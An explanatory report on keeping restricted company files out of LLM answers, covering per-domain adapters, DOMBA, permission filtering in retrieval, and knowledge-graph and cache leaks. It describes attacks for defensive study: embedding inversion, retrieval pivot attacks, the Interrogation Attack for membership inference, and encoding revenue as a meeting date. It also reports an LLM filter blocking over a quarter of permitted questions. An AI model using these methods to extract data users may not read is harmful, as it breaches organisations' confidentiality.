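The shortcut always finds the largest block if the people in it exactly match some document's access list. Bhatt and colleagues think such a match is likely in companies, where a few groups usually control access to many documents. This is plausible for SharePoint sites whose files inherit the site's permissions, but less so where staff share files one at a time.

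The shortcut is also fast. The number of comparisons is roughly the number of distinct lists times the number of documents, so 200 lists and a million documents need about 200 million comparisons.

Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, which lets organisations fine-tune models on their own files, includes an early version of this method. In its 2025 launch post, Microsoft said that a tuned model keeps the access lists of its training data and checks who can read the data against who can use the model. Microsoft also states that tuned agents "only return information that users are authorized to access". That claim is too broad if "information" includes conclusions, because a model trained on Chen's three files could still reveal the Leeds closure by combining them.

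Microsoft is moving Copilot Tuning to Copilot Studio, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice. New tuning was to stop by 20 August 2026 during the move, with general availability planned from December. Agents that already use fine-tuned models keep working. An earlier notice, reposted in itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, says that a tuned agent learns from a snapshot of the files, so the organisation must retrain it when the content in SharePoint changes.

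### One adapter per security domain

With the block of nine, Dee has no model and Ben's model has learned nothing about the restructuring. The company could train a full model for each block, but one shared base model with a separate adapter for each security domain is cheaper. *SEQR* (2025), a paper on choosing between adapters, credits an earlier system, AdapterSwap, with dividing data among adapters to control access. Jayaraman and colleagues developed the idea further and proved that their designs keep the domains separate.

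The four-person company would have four adapters, one each for the handbook, the two sales files, the plan and the payroll. During training, each batch of text comes from one domain and changes only that domain's adapter. When Chen asks a question, the surrounding system uses Chen's login to look up the permitted domains and switches on the handbook and sales adapters. Chen's answer depends only on the public base model and on weights trained on files Chen may read. Chen never supplies the list of domains, so claiming to be the chief executive in the prompt does not switch on any other adapters.

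Jayaraman and colleagues also trained a single adapter on all the data, with the permission stated in a prefix to each question, such as "use domain 1". This gave almost no access control. The prefixes differed by only a word or two, and the researchers concluded that the model tended to ignore the difference.

Software outside the model should therefore choose the adapter. *Secure LLM inference* (Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues) describes an open-source system in which a gateway checks the user's login and the company's policy before a request reaches the model. Users without permission get answers from the base model alone.

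*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) instead ties each adapter to a secret key in the prompt. In its tests, leaks of personal details fell substantially when the key was wrong or missing, but it leaves to future work protection against attackers who adapt to the system. It also notes that the key controls which adapter is used, not what that adapter has learned. This is true of every design of this kind. If someone puts the payroll in the sales folder before training, the sales adapter learns it, and the gateway will correctly give Chen that adapter.

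### Users with several domains

All four employees have access to more than one domain. Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways to serve such users.

The first, called Activate, switches on all the user's adapters at once and averages their activations. It needs no extra training, but the adapters interfere with one another. The researchers found "catastrophic performance degradation" beyond two domains.

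Merge combines the adapters' weights into a single new adapter before anyone uses it. The researchers compared several merging methods and chose one based on singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its main components. Merged adapters performed better than Activate with three or more domains, but their performance also fell with each domain added.

Union trains a new adapter on all the files in a combination. Chen's adapter would train on the handbook and the sales files together, so no merging is needed. Union gave the best results but needs the most training.

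With $n$ domains there are $2^n - 1$ possible combinations, not counting the empty one. Four domains give 15, ten give 1,023 and twenty give more than a million. A company only has to train the combinations that its staff actually hold, which is at most one per user. The four-person company needs four adapters. Ana's trains on five files, Ben's on four, Chen's on three and Dee's on two, so the company still has to train on a file 14 times instead of five. If Chen temporarily takes over the payroll, the company has to train a fifth adapter.

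Later work has returned to ways of combining adapters that need less compute. When a user asks a question, *PermDoRA* (2026) combines the adapters for that user's permitted domains into one. It describes each adapter's changes by direction and size, which makes interference between adapters easier to study. It measures how well attacks can tell the domains apart, but offers no formal privacy guarantee.

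### The utility gap

To check that the adapters really are separate, Jayaraman and colleagues measure how much worse the model does when the wrong adapter is on. Take two sets of domains, $S_i$ and $S_j$, that have nothing in common. Ask questions about $S_i$, first with the adapters for $S_i$ and then with those for $S_j$, and let $U$ be the model's score in each case. The utility gap is the average difference over all such pairs:

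$$\Delta_U = \mathbb{E}_{S_i, S_j}\Big[\,\big|\,U(S_i \text{ adapters}) - U(S_j \text{ adapters})\,\big|\,\Big].$$

If a model answers 60 per cent of the sales questions correctly with the sales adapter and 10 per cent with the payroll adapter, the gap for that pair is 0.50.

One of the tests used SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that the researchers divided into ten domains such as geography, music and sports. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. For users with two domains, the gaps in accuracy were:

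| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Merge | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Union | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The low figures for Activate and Merge are not evidence of leakage, because the forbidden adapters were off in all three methods. The gap shrinks when interference makes the permitted adapters worse, since this leaves less difference between the right adapters and the wrong ones. A model that had learned nothing would have a gap of zero, yet it would leak nothing. The researchers therefore put more trust in a second measure, which tests whether an auditor can tell which domain is active.

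The large gap for Union comes mostly from memorised questions. In a separate comparison, Llama adapters each trained on one domain answered 55 per cent of their training questions correctly but only 2 per cent of new ones. A single adapter trained on all ten domains answered only 17 per cent of new questions correctly, so a gap of 0.59 is only possible on questions from the training data. Such recall is useful if Chen wants a price from the price list, but it is little evidence that the adapter would help with a question that no file answers directly.

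The fall from 17 to 2 per cent also shows a drawback of separation. Jayaraman and colleagues explain that each small adapter was trained on only a fraction of an already small collection. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that separate sets of weights break up what a model could learn from all the data together. In most of the other tests, however, the separate adapters did about as well on new questions as the shared one. Jayaraman and colleagues ran each training setup only once, and they write that their designs become either inaccurate or expensive beyond a handful of domains.

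### Choosing among many experts

*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also trains one adapter, called an expert, for each domain. Because some users are allowed to read dozens of domains, the system uses only the experts most relevant to the question, by default three, from those the user is allowed to use.

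The choice of experts can also leak restricted information. Many modern models use a gate, a component that learns from all the training data which expert should handle which text. If the company trained a gate on all five files, changing the payroll file could change how the gate ranks the handbook and sales experts, and so change Chen's answers. This would violate non-interference even if the payroll expert stayed off.

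Tiwari and colleagues choose experts without a learned gate. If the user says which domain the text belongs to, the system looks up which permitted experts did best on sample text from that domain. Otherwise, it compares an embedding of the beginning of the user's text with a stored embedding for each permitted domain. The system also gives a small bonus to experts with more training data, because they tend to be better, and calculates this bonus from permitted domains only. *SEQR* also has no learned gate, but it picks the adapter that produces the strongest activations.

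A third version first sorts the domains into clusters, which speeds up the search when there are very many. It recalculates the centre of each cluster using only permitted domains, but the sorting uses every domain. A change to the payroll could therefore put the permitted experts into different clusters and alter which ones Chen gets. Strictly, this breaks non-interference, although the paper presents all three versions as secure. Comparing the text directly with each permitted domain avoids this flaw.

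The system then combines the experts' predictions for the next token, which is a word or part of a word:

$$p(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, p_j(t).$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts, $p_j(t)$ is the probability that expert $j$ gives to token $t$, and the weight $w_j$ is larger for experts that predicted the earlier text more accurately. Suppose there are two experts and the first gave the earlier text three times the probability that the second did, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If they give "Manchester" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined probability is 0.65.

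The researchers tested two language models, GPT-2 on posts from 50 Reddit forums and OPT on 79 code repositories. They treated each forum or repository as a security domain and measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

On the forum posts, GPT-2's average perplexity was 55.5 before fine-tuning and 29.8 after ordinary fine-tuning on all 50 forums, which provides no access control. The secure system reduced perplexity by about 38 per cent for users with access to every forum, compared with 48 per cent for the unsecured model. For users with access to only one forum, it reduced perplexity by 11.5 per cent. On code, it reduced perplexity by 44 to 62 per cent with full access, depending on the programming language, compared with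 roughly 75 per cent without security.

Related domains can partly make up for a missing one. When the forum a text came from was off limits, the best improvement was only about 8 per cent lower than when it was allowed. A company is most likely to see this benefit if its departments write about similar things. Merging the experts' weights was again worse than keeping them separate, with a reduction of 29 per cent instead of 38.

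With 10,000 domains to choose from, the system took 10.6 seconds to generate 500 tokens, 1.9 per cent longer than the 10.4 seconds a single model took. But it needed three graphics processors to run its three experts side by side, each using up to 13 per cent more memory than the single model, so the hardware cost is about three times as high. The tests used only GPT-2 and OPT, which are far weaker than current models, so the size of the improvement may be different today.

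### Limiting what one half of the data can reveal

These designs prevent users from benefiting from restricted files at all, even in harmless ways. For example, one department may have too few emails to teach a model how the company writes them, and most of what the model would learn from other departments' emails isn't secret. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) is designed to keep this general knowledge while blocking the secrets.

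The method divides the company's access levels into two halves and trains a model on the data from each. Suppose the restructuring plan is in the first half. After "The Leeds office will close on", the first model gives "31" a high probability, but nothing in the second model's training data makes it likely. The system combines the two probabilities into a score close to the lower one, so a token generally scores highly only if both models find it likely. Ordinary phrases appear in both halves, so they still score highly.

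Someone with permission to read the plan should still benefit from it. For that access level, the company fine-tunes a copy of the second model on the plan, so that both models have learned its contents.

The system needs a way to tell when one model knows something that the other doesn't. Segal and colleagues explain this with four possible tokens:

| | a | b, c and d, each |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, probability | 0.70 | 0.10 |
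| Model 2, probability | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Model 1, relative probability | 4.30 | 0.61 |
| Model 2, relative probability | 30.9 | 0.32 |
| Lower relative probability | 4.30 | 0.32 |
| Combined model, probability | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Model 2 assigns *a* 97 times the probability of any alternative, while model 1 assigns it only seven times. The more likely explanation is that model 2 has learned something specific about *a*. Dividing the first row by the second is misleading here, because the results, 0.72 for *a* and 10 for the others, suggest that *b*, *c* and *d* are secrets of model 1.

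Segal and colleagues therefore divide each probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities that the same model gives. With four tokens, this is the fourth root of their product, which is 0.163 for model 1 and 0.031 for model 2. For a model $M$, a token $t$ and the preceding text $c$, the result is the relative probability:

$$rp_M(t \mid c) = \frac{p_M(t \mid c)}{\mathrm{GM}_{t'}\big(p_M(t' \mid c)\big)}.$$

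On this scale, model 2's relative probability for token a is about 7.2 times model 1's. DOMBA takes the lower relative probability for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the combined model, token a is 13.5 times as likely as each alternative, which is much closer to the ratio of 7 in model 1 than to the ratio of 97 in model 2. The probability of token a is still higher than in model 1 because DOMBA also uses model 2's lower relative probabilities for b, c and d.

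The paper proves a limit on how far the combined model $M$ can go beyond either of the two models, $M_1$ and $M_2$. For every token and for both $i = 1$ and $i = 2$,

$$\frac{rp_M(t \mid c)}{rp_{M_i}(t \mid c)} \le \lambda \sqrt{\mathrm{MAE}_c(M_1, M_2)}.$$

MAE, the mean absolute exposure, is the geometric mean, over all tokens, of the factor by which the two models' scores differ. The constant $\lambda$ is 1 if the system takes the lower score, and 2 if it uses the harmonic mean, a softer alternative. In words, the combined model cannot score any token much higher than the lower of the two models' scores, provided that those scores are similar for most tokens.

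In the example, the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 7.2 for a and 1.9 for each of the other tokens. The geometric mean of these factors is 2.7, and its square root is about 1.64. The combined model therefore gives no token more than 1.64 times the probability that either model gives it. Segal and colleagues prove that no other way of combining two models can guarantee a lower limit.

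The limit applies to one token at a time, so it weakens for longer secrets. Over ten tokens, a factor of 1.64 per token could compound to about 140. The method also doesn't satisfy non-interference, since a change to the restructuring plan can slightly change the answers Chen receives.

### DOMBA's results and its assumption

In one test, the researchers used 10,829 recipes in ten groups, such as pizza, and treated each group as an access level. They then measured perplexity on kinds of recipe that no model had trained on.

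| Model | Perplexity on other recipes |
|---|---|
| One unsecured model trained on everything | 19.9 |
| DOMBA | 25.19 |
| A separate model for each access level | 45.15 |

DOMBA was therefore much closer to the unsecured model than to the separate ones. It also had a lower perplexity than the separate models on new recipes from the user's own access level (16.85 against 27.87). With film reviews, its advantage on other films was smaller (52.22 against 63.39).

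To test security, the researchers used the model's probabilities to try to tell ingredients typical of one restricted kind of dish from ordinary ingredients. Given one of each, the attack identified the restricted dish's ingredient about 81 per cent of the time against the unsecured model and 54 per cent against DOMBA, where guessing would give 50. On the film reviews, where the secrets were cast members' names, the attack succeeded against DOMBA 62 per cent of the time, so some information still leaked.

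With DOMBA and its variants, the combined model never favoured a token more than 4.69 times as strongly as whichever of the two models favoured it less. With an ordinary average of the two models' predictions, the highest ratio was 13 billion, because an average can be high when only one model's prediction is high.

All of this assumes the two halves share no secrets. If the plan is in one half and an email about the Leeds closure is in the other, both models can learn the closing date and the system will let it through. The company therefore has to put access levels that share secrets in the same half. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations can do this because an organisation's documents cover diverse topics, but they have not tested it. Recipes and films are also unusually easy to separate. A restructuring would normally leave traces in finance, personnel and sales, and a company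 would need to know what its secrets are before it could sort its files by them.

The researchers also tested an old, small model, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, which has 117 million weights. They chose it partly because it had trained on older books and so knew little about the films and recipes. The mathematics applies to any model that predicts the next token, but the experiment doesn't show how much a current model would gain or leak. The researchers also didn't test users with several access levels, although everyone in the four-person company has more than one.

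Running two models for every answer costs more than running one. Segal and colleagues suggest training a single model to imitate the pair. The proof would not automatically cover that new model, so the company would have to test it separately.

Methods that exclude restricted files altogether are safer for information such as payroll records or plans for an unannounced closure, since a user can't extract data that the weights were never trained on. DOMBA makes more sense where each department has too little text to train on and a small leak would do little harm.

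| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for a block of people and files (Bhatt and colleagues) | Files a user may not read have no influence | Some people or files are left out | A team that shares most of its files |
| One adapter per domain, activated together or merged (Jayaraman and colleagues) | The same | Quality falls as users hold more domains | Users with one or two domains |
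| One adapter per combination (Jayaraman and colleagues) | The same | Repeated training, and a new run for each new combination | A few combinations that rarely change |
| Modular experts (Tiwari and colleagues) | The same, if the choice of experts also uses only permitted data | Hardware for several experts per answer | Many domains, with users who hold several |
| DOMBA (Segal and colleagues) | Limited influence, if the two halves share no secrets | Two models per answer | Unrelated topics with little text each |

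## Retrieving only what every reader may see

A company that separates its data through training has to decide who may read what before the training starts. With retrieval-augmented generation, it can leave that decision until someone asks a question, because the system can check the user's login against each file's access control list at every search. If Chen takes over payroll for a week, an administrator adds Chen to one list without retraining the model.

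### Where the system can check permissions

Suppose Chen asks the company's assistant, "Is anything changing for our Leeds customers this spring?" The system can deal with permissions at four points:

1. During indexing, before anyone asks a question, software splits each file into passages and stores them with their embeddings. It can copy the file's access list onto every passage, or leave a very sensitive file out.
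2. Before the search, the system can look up Chen's permissions and search only the passages Chen may read.
3. After searching all the passages, the system can discard any results Chen may not read.
4. Once the model has written an answer, a scanner can block it if it seems to contain restricted information.

Both checks around the search depend on the access lists copied during indexing, though copying the lists doesn't by itself determine what Chen may see. If a passage has no list, the system has nothing to compare with Chen's login. The lists also have to be right, because a filter enforces mistaken permissions too. The check on the finished answer is the least reliable, because the answer's sentences don't list their sources.

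*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that few specify which kind of leak their method is meant to prevent. The stage at which data is protected matters because protection at one stage can interfere with the next. For example, if a company deletes all names from its files before indexing, nobody can search for a customer by name.

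Most research on attacks against these systems is about planting misleading or malicious text in the document store, not getting private information out of it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 64 papers on attacks, of which 42 dealt mainly with planting text and only 16 with extracting private information.

### Filtering after the search

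A company can add a filter after almost any search engine, because the search itself doesn't change. But the filter may leave few passages. Suppose the company has grown and Chen may read 1 per cent of its passages. If relevance has nothing to do with permission, each of the top 20 results has a 1 per cent chance of being readable, so on average Chen gets 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 passages. The chance that the filter discards all 20 is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. To get an average of ten readable passages, the system would have to fetch 1,000.

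The passages most relevant to a person's question are often ones that person is allowed to read. Salespeople mostly ask about sales, so Chen would usually get more than this. The Leeds question is an exception because the passages that match it best are in the restructuring plan and in managers' emails about it. The filter discards those passages, and the useful line in the price list may have ranked below the top 20.

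These gaps can reveal information. If Chen gets 20 results for Bristol and two for Leeds, Chen can guess that the company has restricted files about Leeds. Hiding the number of results doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a passage from the price list ranks twentieth, and somebody adds a paragraph about Leeds to the restructuring plan. The new paragraph pushes the price list passage down to twenty-first, below the cutoff, and the filter then removes the new paragraph. Chen's answer no longer mentions delivery rates, so a file Chen isn't allowed to read has changed what Chen sees. This violates non-interference, even though no forbidden text reached the model.

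The system can instead keep fetching results until it has 20 that Chen may read. If it ranks every passage exactly, it gets the same 20 as a search of only Chen's files. The search still takes longer when it has to skip many forbidden passages, so a patient user might learn something from the delays.

### Filtering before the search

Searching only permitted passages avoids these gaps, but it is harder to do quickly. Comparing a question with millions of embeddings one by one is slow, so most large systems use an approximate index. A popular type, HNSW, links each embedding to similar ones. The search starts at a set entry point, follows links towards embeddings closer to the question, and keeps a list of the best candidates found so far. A longer list makes the search slower but more accurate.

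If a single index covers everyone's files, most of its links may lead to passages Chen can't read. A search that refused to follow those links could get stuck before reaching the passages Chen can read. Many systems therefore search first and filter afterwards. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, modelled what this does to accuracy. Let $k$ be the number of results the user wants, $s$ the share of passages the user may read, and $e$ the length of the candidate list. Recall, the share of the correct results that the search finds, is at first roughly

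$$R = \frac{e\,s}{k}.$$

If Chen wants ten results and may read 1 per cent of the passages, a search that lists 100 candidates finds about one of the ten passages it should, a recall of 0.1. A list of 1,000, a typical maximum, would contain only ten readable candidates on average. These estimates assume that relevance and permission are unrelated.

The company could build a separate index for each role. Searches would then be fast and need no filter, but the system would have to store many passages several times. If each of the four employees has a different role, the five files would take up the space of 14, or 2.8 times the storage. Copying embeddings still takes far less compute than training an adapter for each combination.

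HoneyBee looks for a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. In the four-person company, Dee could have an index of the handbook and the payroll, while Ana, Ben and Chen share an index of all five files. The system would store seven files instead of five, or 1.4 times as much. Chen's searches would still need a filter, but Dee's would not.

To find such arrangements, the software starts with one index for everybody. It repeatedly moves roles from the largest index into a new one, choosing the role that saves the most search time per unit of extra storage. It stops when it reaches a storage limit.

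Zhong and colleagues tested this on a million rows of Wikipedia text with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. Every method had to reach 95 per cent recall. The speed gains below are relative to searching one shared index and then filtering the results.

| Permission pattern | Average share a user may read | HoneyBee storage | HoneyBee speed | Storage with one index per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
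| Hierarchy of departments and offices | 3.6% | 1.4× | 6× | 3.5× |
| Layered roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | 3× | more than 2× | 7× |
| Layered roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | 3.2× | little gain | 7× |
| Random permissions | 5.4% | 1.9× | 1.3× | 3.8× |

HoneyBee helps most when each user may read only a small part of the data and permissions follow the structure of the organisation. Filtering after retrieval already works fairly well when each user may read a quarter of the data. If permissions are random, the files don't divide into clear groups. Permissions in a company whose staff have shared files one at a time for years may be closer to random than its organisation chart suggests.

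The researchers also tried building an index for each combination of roles that users hold. Where users had several roles, these indexes took 75 to 408 times the storage of a single index, but searches were less than twice as fast as with one index per role.

Some newer indexes, such as ACORN, apply the permission filter during the search itself. ACORN adapts HNSW to handle searches with conditions better. Combining HoneyBee with ACORN made searches about three times as fast as ACORN alone and used 1.2 times the storage. When somebody is hired into an existing role, the system only has to record which indexes that person's searches should use. Once more than about five roles had been added, however, rebuilding all the indexes gave faster searches than adding to the old ones.

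Zhong and colleagues designed HoneyBee to save time and storage, so it doesn't consider how sensitive a file is. In a shared index, forbidden passages also affect the links that a search follows, and could slightly change which permitted passages it finds. Strict non-interference requires the index Chen searches to contain only passages Chen may read. A company could keep the payroll and similarly sensitive files in separate indexes, and accept a shared index with a filter for the rest.

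### Embeddings, caches and summaries

A retrieval system stores many things besides the files themselves, and anything it computes from a restricted file may reveal what the file contains.

An embedding is a list of numbers, but an attacker can use it to reconstruct the original text. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, include this attack, called embedding inversion, among the three threats they consider most severe. An attacker can compute embeddings for many public sentences, train a model to turn those embeddings back into sentences, and then run the model on embeddings copied from the company's index.

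Somebody who knows which embedding software the company uses can also test guesses. Chen could compute embeddings for "The Leeds office will close" and "The Bristol office will close" and see which is closer to an embedding taken from the restructuring plan. The company should therefore restrict direct access to the index at least as tightly as it restricts the files. Mu and colleagues review defences including homomorphic encryption, which lets software compute with encrypted data without decrypting it.

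Caches can bypass the permission filter. To save time and money, a system may store answers and reuse them when somebody asks a similar question. Suppose Ana asks what is happening in Leeds and gets an answer based on the restructuring plan. If Chen later asks almost the same thing, the system may return Ana's answer without running a search, so it never applies the permission filter. The safest solution is to keep a separate cache for each set of permissions, so that only people who may read the same files share answers.

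A summary needs the permissions of all its sources together. If the system writes a summary $r$ from documents $d_1, \dots, d_j$, the people who may read it are

$$\ell(r) = \ell(d_1) \cap \ell(d_2) \cap \dots \cap \ell(d_j).$$

Ana, Ben and Chen may read the price list, but only Ana and Ben may read the restructuring plan, so only they may read a summary of both. Only Ana may read a summary of all five files. These limits apply even if a summary mentions only prices, because the plan may have influenced what the model included. If Chen needs a summary, the system can write another one from the files Chen may read.

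### Links in a knowledge graph

Some systems also build a knowledge graph, a network that links people, places and projects to the passages that mention them. After an ordinary search, the system follows these links to find related material. This helps with questions whose answers are spread across several documents, but it can bypass the permission filter.

Chen's question about Leeds might retrieve a passage from the price list that mentions the Leeds office. The graph links that passage to an entry for the office, which links to the restructuring plan. Although the system filtered the search correctly, it then follows both links and adds the plan to the model's prompt.

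In *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, Thornton (2026) measured how often this happens. The main test used 1,000 invented documents from four organisations that shared one system. The user was an engineer at one of the organisations who could read only its public and internal documents. With ordinary search, none of 350 everyday questions retrieved anything forbidden. When the system also followed the graph, 95 per cent of the questions retrieved forbidden items, and on average about 16 of the 110 items in the prompt were forbidden.

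Seventy per cent of questions leaked on 50,000 Enron emails, with departments as the boundaries, and 9 per cent leaked on the annual reports of 20 companies. Leaks were more common where documents on different sides of a boundary mentioned more of the same people and things. In the main test, employees' names formed the connection in 31 per cent of the everyday questions that leaked. In about half, there was no obvious shared name, and the software had linked documents through details such as dates and sums of money.

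These leaks happened without an attacker. When Thornton planted passages designed to steer the search, every test question leaked, but the average number of forbidden items was only slightly higher than for similar questions without planted passages. These figures count the items that reached the prompt, and the model may not repeat all of them. In a further test, forbidden material also affected the answers of three commercial models.

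The remedy is to recheck permissions on every item the graph search reaches. This removed all the measured leaks in all three collections and took less than a millisecond. Zero leaks is unsurprising, because the filter removed exactly the items that the measure counted as leaks. The number of items that remained is more informative. It was over 50, five times as many as ordinary search supplied, so the graph was still useful.

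An entry such as "Leeds office" belongs to no single document and has no permissions of its own. Thornton's filter therefore removes all such entries from the prompt, which can make answers less complete. There is good reason to be strict, because the system gives the model each entry's name, type and three main relations, one of which could be the closing date. Thornton didn't count these entries as leaks, so the figures may understate how much the unprotected system revealed.

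A finer approach gives each relation the permissions of the passage it came from. Chen could then see that the Leeds office appears in the handbook and the price list, but not that it closes on 31 March. If two documents each state the same relation, anyone who may read either one can see it. But a summary combines its sources, so its readers need permission for all of them.

The point at which a graph search checks permissions can also affect the answer. Thornton's software follows links for two steps without checking permissions, then discards the forbidden items. Thornton considers this as secure as stopping at each forbidden item, and both methods do keep forbidden text out of the prompt. But the search collects at most 100 items, so forbidden items can take the places of permitted ones and change the answer. Stopping at each forbidden item avoids this and wastes less work.

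Relations in a graph are worth protecting even when nobody can see the graph. *GraphSteal* (2026) reconstructed relations in a graph of hospital data from a system's answers. In one targeted test, about 91 per cent of the relations it produced were correct, and it recovered about 88 per cent of the target relations. In broader tests, systems that retrieved a large part of the graph at once were more vulnerable than those that explored it step by step.

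### Finding out whether a document is in the store

Sometimes the secret is that a document exists. Suppose Chen finds an unsigned page in the printer describing the closure of the Leeds office, and doesn't know whether it is a real plan or speculation. If Chen can tell that the same page is in the company's document store, the plan becomes much more credible. Membership inference means working out from a system's outputs whether it holds a particular record.

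*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Interrogation Attack, which tests whether a retrieval system holds a particular document. A language model reads the document and writes a one-line description of its topic and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. Another model answers the questions from the document. The attacker then puts the questions to the retrieval system, each with the description attached so that the search will find the document if it is there.

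Let $g_i$ be the correct answer to question $i$ and $r_i$ the system's answer. With $n$ questions, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i = \text{don't know}]\Big),$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for "don't know". Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A system that gets 27 of 30 questions right and answers "don't know" once scores 0.88. One that gets 12 right and answers "don't know" 14 times scores 0.17, so it probably doesn't have the document.

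Naseh and colleagues tested the attack with four models on scientific and medical documents, half of which were in the store. It correctly determined whether a document was in the store 84 to 96 per cent of the time and cost less than two cents per document. It was also hard to notice, as a detector based on GPT-4o flagged about 1 per cent of its questions, compared with 63 to 100 per cent of the prompts from earlier attacks, many of which contained explicit requests for the system to repeat its documents. The attack is weaker when the model can answer the questions from general knowledge.

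Filtering before the search removes this risk for documents that the user may not read. If the system searches only Chen's files, it never retrieves the restructuring plan for Chen, however closely the question matches it. For any threshold $t$ that Chen might choose,

$$\Pr[S > t \mid \text{plan in the store}] = \Pr[S > t \mid \text{plan not in the store}].$$

The score is equally likely to pass the threshold in both cases, so Chen learns nothing from it. Because this follows from non-interference, it also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet. It holds only if nothing else in the system, such as a shared cache or index, lets the plan affect Chen's answers.

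Filtering after the search is weaker. If the system retrieves three passages for each question and one of them is the plan, the filter leaves the model with only two, which could noticeably change its answers. A scanner on the finished answer may be worse still. If it blocks an answer for resembling the plan, the refusal suggests that the plan exists.

Some services are meant to answer from documents that their users can't open, so a permission filter is no help. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, give the example of a medical chatbot that uses other patients' records. Their defence, Mirabel, is based on the observation that an attacker's question is usually much closer to one document than to any other. The system hides the closest document if its similarity to the question exceeds

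$$\tau = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n} + \frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the question's similarity to all the documents except the closest. The constant $c$ sets how often the system should flag an ordinary question by chance, and is 2.97 for a rate of 5 per cent. With 10,000 documents, the system hides a document if its similarity is more than about five standard deviations above the mean.

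In Choi and colleagues' tests, Mirabel cut the Interrogation Attack's average advantage over guessing from 35 percentage points to 3. A GPT-4o filter caught fewer than 2 per cent of the attack questions aimed at documents in the store. With Mirabel, the share of ordinary trivia questions answered correctly fell only slightly, from 73 to 70 per cent in one set and from 27 to 25 per cent in another. A version with differential privacy answered only 26 per cent of the first set and 3 per cent of the second correctly.

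The trivia answers came from Wikipedia, where several passages often contain the same fact. A company's discount for schools may appear in just one line of one file. Mirabel could flag a precise question about it as an attack and hide the only passage that answers it. The method therefore suits services like the medical chatbot better than an assistant whose users are allowed to open the documents anyway.

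### Using a language model as the filter

Access lists take work to maintain, and they treat a file as a whole even when only one paragraph is sensitive. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tried letting a language model decide what each role may know. An administrator describes the roles in ordinary English. The model works out which roles might reasonably ask a question, and the system rejects the question if the user's role isn't one of them. Otherwise, the system adds the role to the search text, which makes suitable passages more likely to rank highly. The model then writes an answer. A separate model checks the answer against the passages, and the first model checks whether it suits the user's role.

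The researchers had no public test of role-based access for retrieval, so they used 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each type of character can learn only certain spells. They wrote 389 questions, 261 of which the system was supposed to block. ARBITER made the right decision 85 per cent of the time with the best of four models. A conventional filter, which compared the user's role with tags on each spell, was right 91 per cent of the time.

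Lorenzo and colleagues describe the two results as close, but the overall accuracy hides an important difference. Their figures for precision and recall imply roughly these numbers of mistakes:

| | ARBITER | Conventional filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests that got through, of 261 | 24 | 5 |
| Permitted requests blocked, of 128 | 35 | 32 |

ARBITER let through nearly five times as many forbidden requests. The conventional filter also did worse in this test than it would on private files, because the model's original training had covered the spells and it could sometimes describe them without the document. A public model hasn't been trained on the company's payroll, so it couldn't reveal salaries this way.

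Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the gap may be too large for classified systems or tightly regulated finance. They also didn't measure how much the extra checks slow down each answer. ARBITER's main advantage is that an administrator can change a role by rewriting its description, but this also makes it hard to predict exactly what the change will allow.

It makes sense to put such a filter behind a conventional one. Once the system has removed every passage Chen may not read, a language model can look for questions or answers that still seem unsuitable for a salesperson. If the model misses one, it can't expose the payroll file, because that file has already been removed. The model may also block legitimate work, as it did for more than a quarter of the permitted questions in this test.

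### When several people will read the answer

Unlike the answers discussed so far, an email drafted by an assistant has readers other than the person who asked for it. A filter based only on Ana's permissions would have blocked nothing in the attack that disguised revenue of $7 million as a meeting on 7 May.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the system should check the permissions of everyone involved. When Ana asks for a draft reply, the assistant may use only material that Ana and every recipient may read, including people copied in. This is the set $D_U$, with $U$ standing for the sender and all the recipients. It can shrink quickly:

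| Ana writes to | Files the assistant may use without asking |
|---|---|
| Ben | Handbook, playbook, price list, restructuring plan |
| Chen | Handbook, playbook, price list |
| Dee | Handbook, payroll |
| Ben and Dee | Handbook |
| A customer | None |

The assistant can make an exception for material that the sender agrees to share. If Ana reviews each draft before sending it, the assistant can ask her for permission to use a restricted passage. If the assistant sends emails by itself, nobody can give permission, so it has to leave the passage out. In a shared document, the rule covers everyone who can read it, since they would also see an answer written for Ana.

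The same rule applies to fine-tuned models, so the system would normally have to use a public model to reply to an outsider.

Scanning the draft can't replace this check. "How about 7 May?" is a good reply if Ana is free that day, but a leak if the assistant chose the date to match the revenue. A scanner that sees only the words can't tell the two cases apart. It would also have to know what each recipient may read. Tracking where the assistant got its information helps, but the system must then compare those sources with the recipients' permissions, which the rule already requires.

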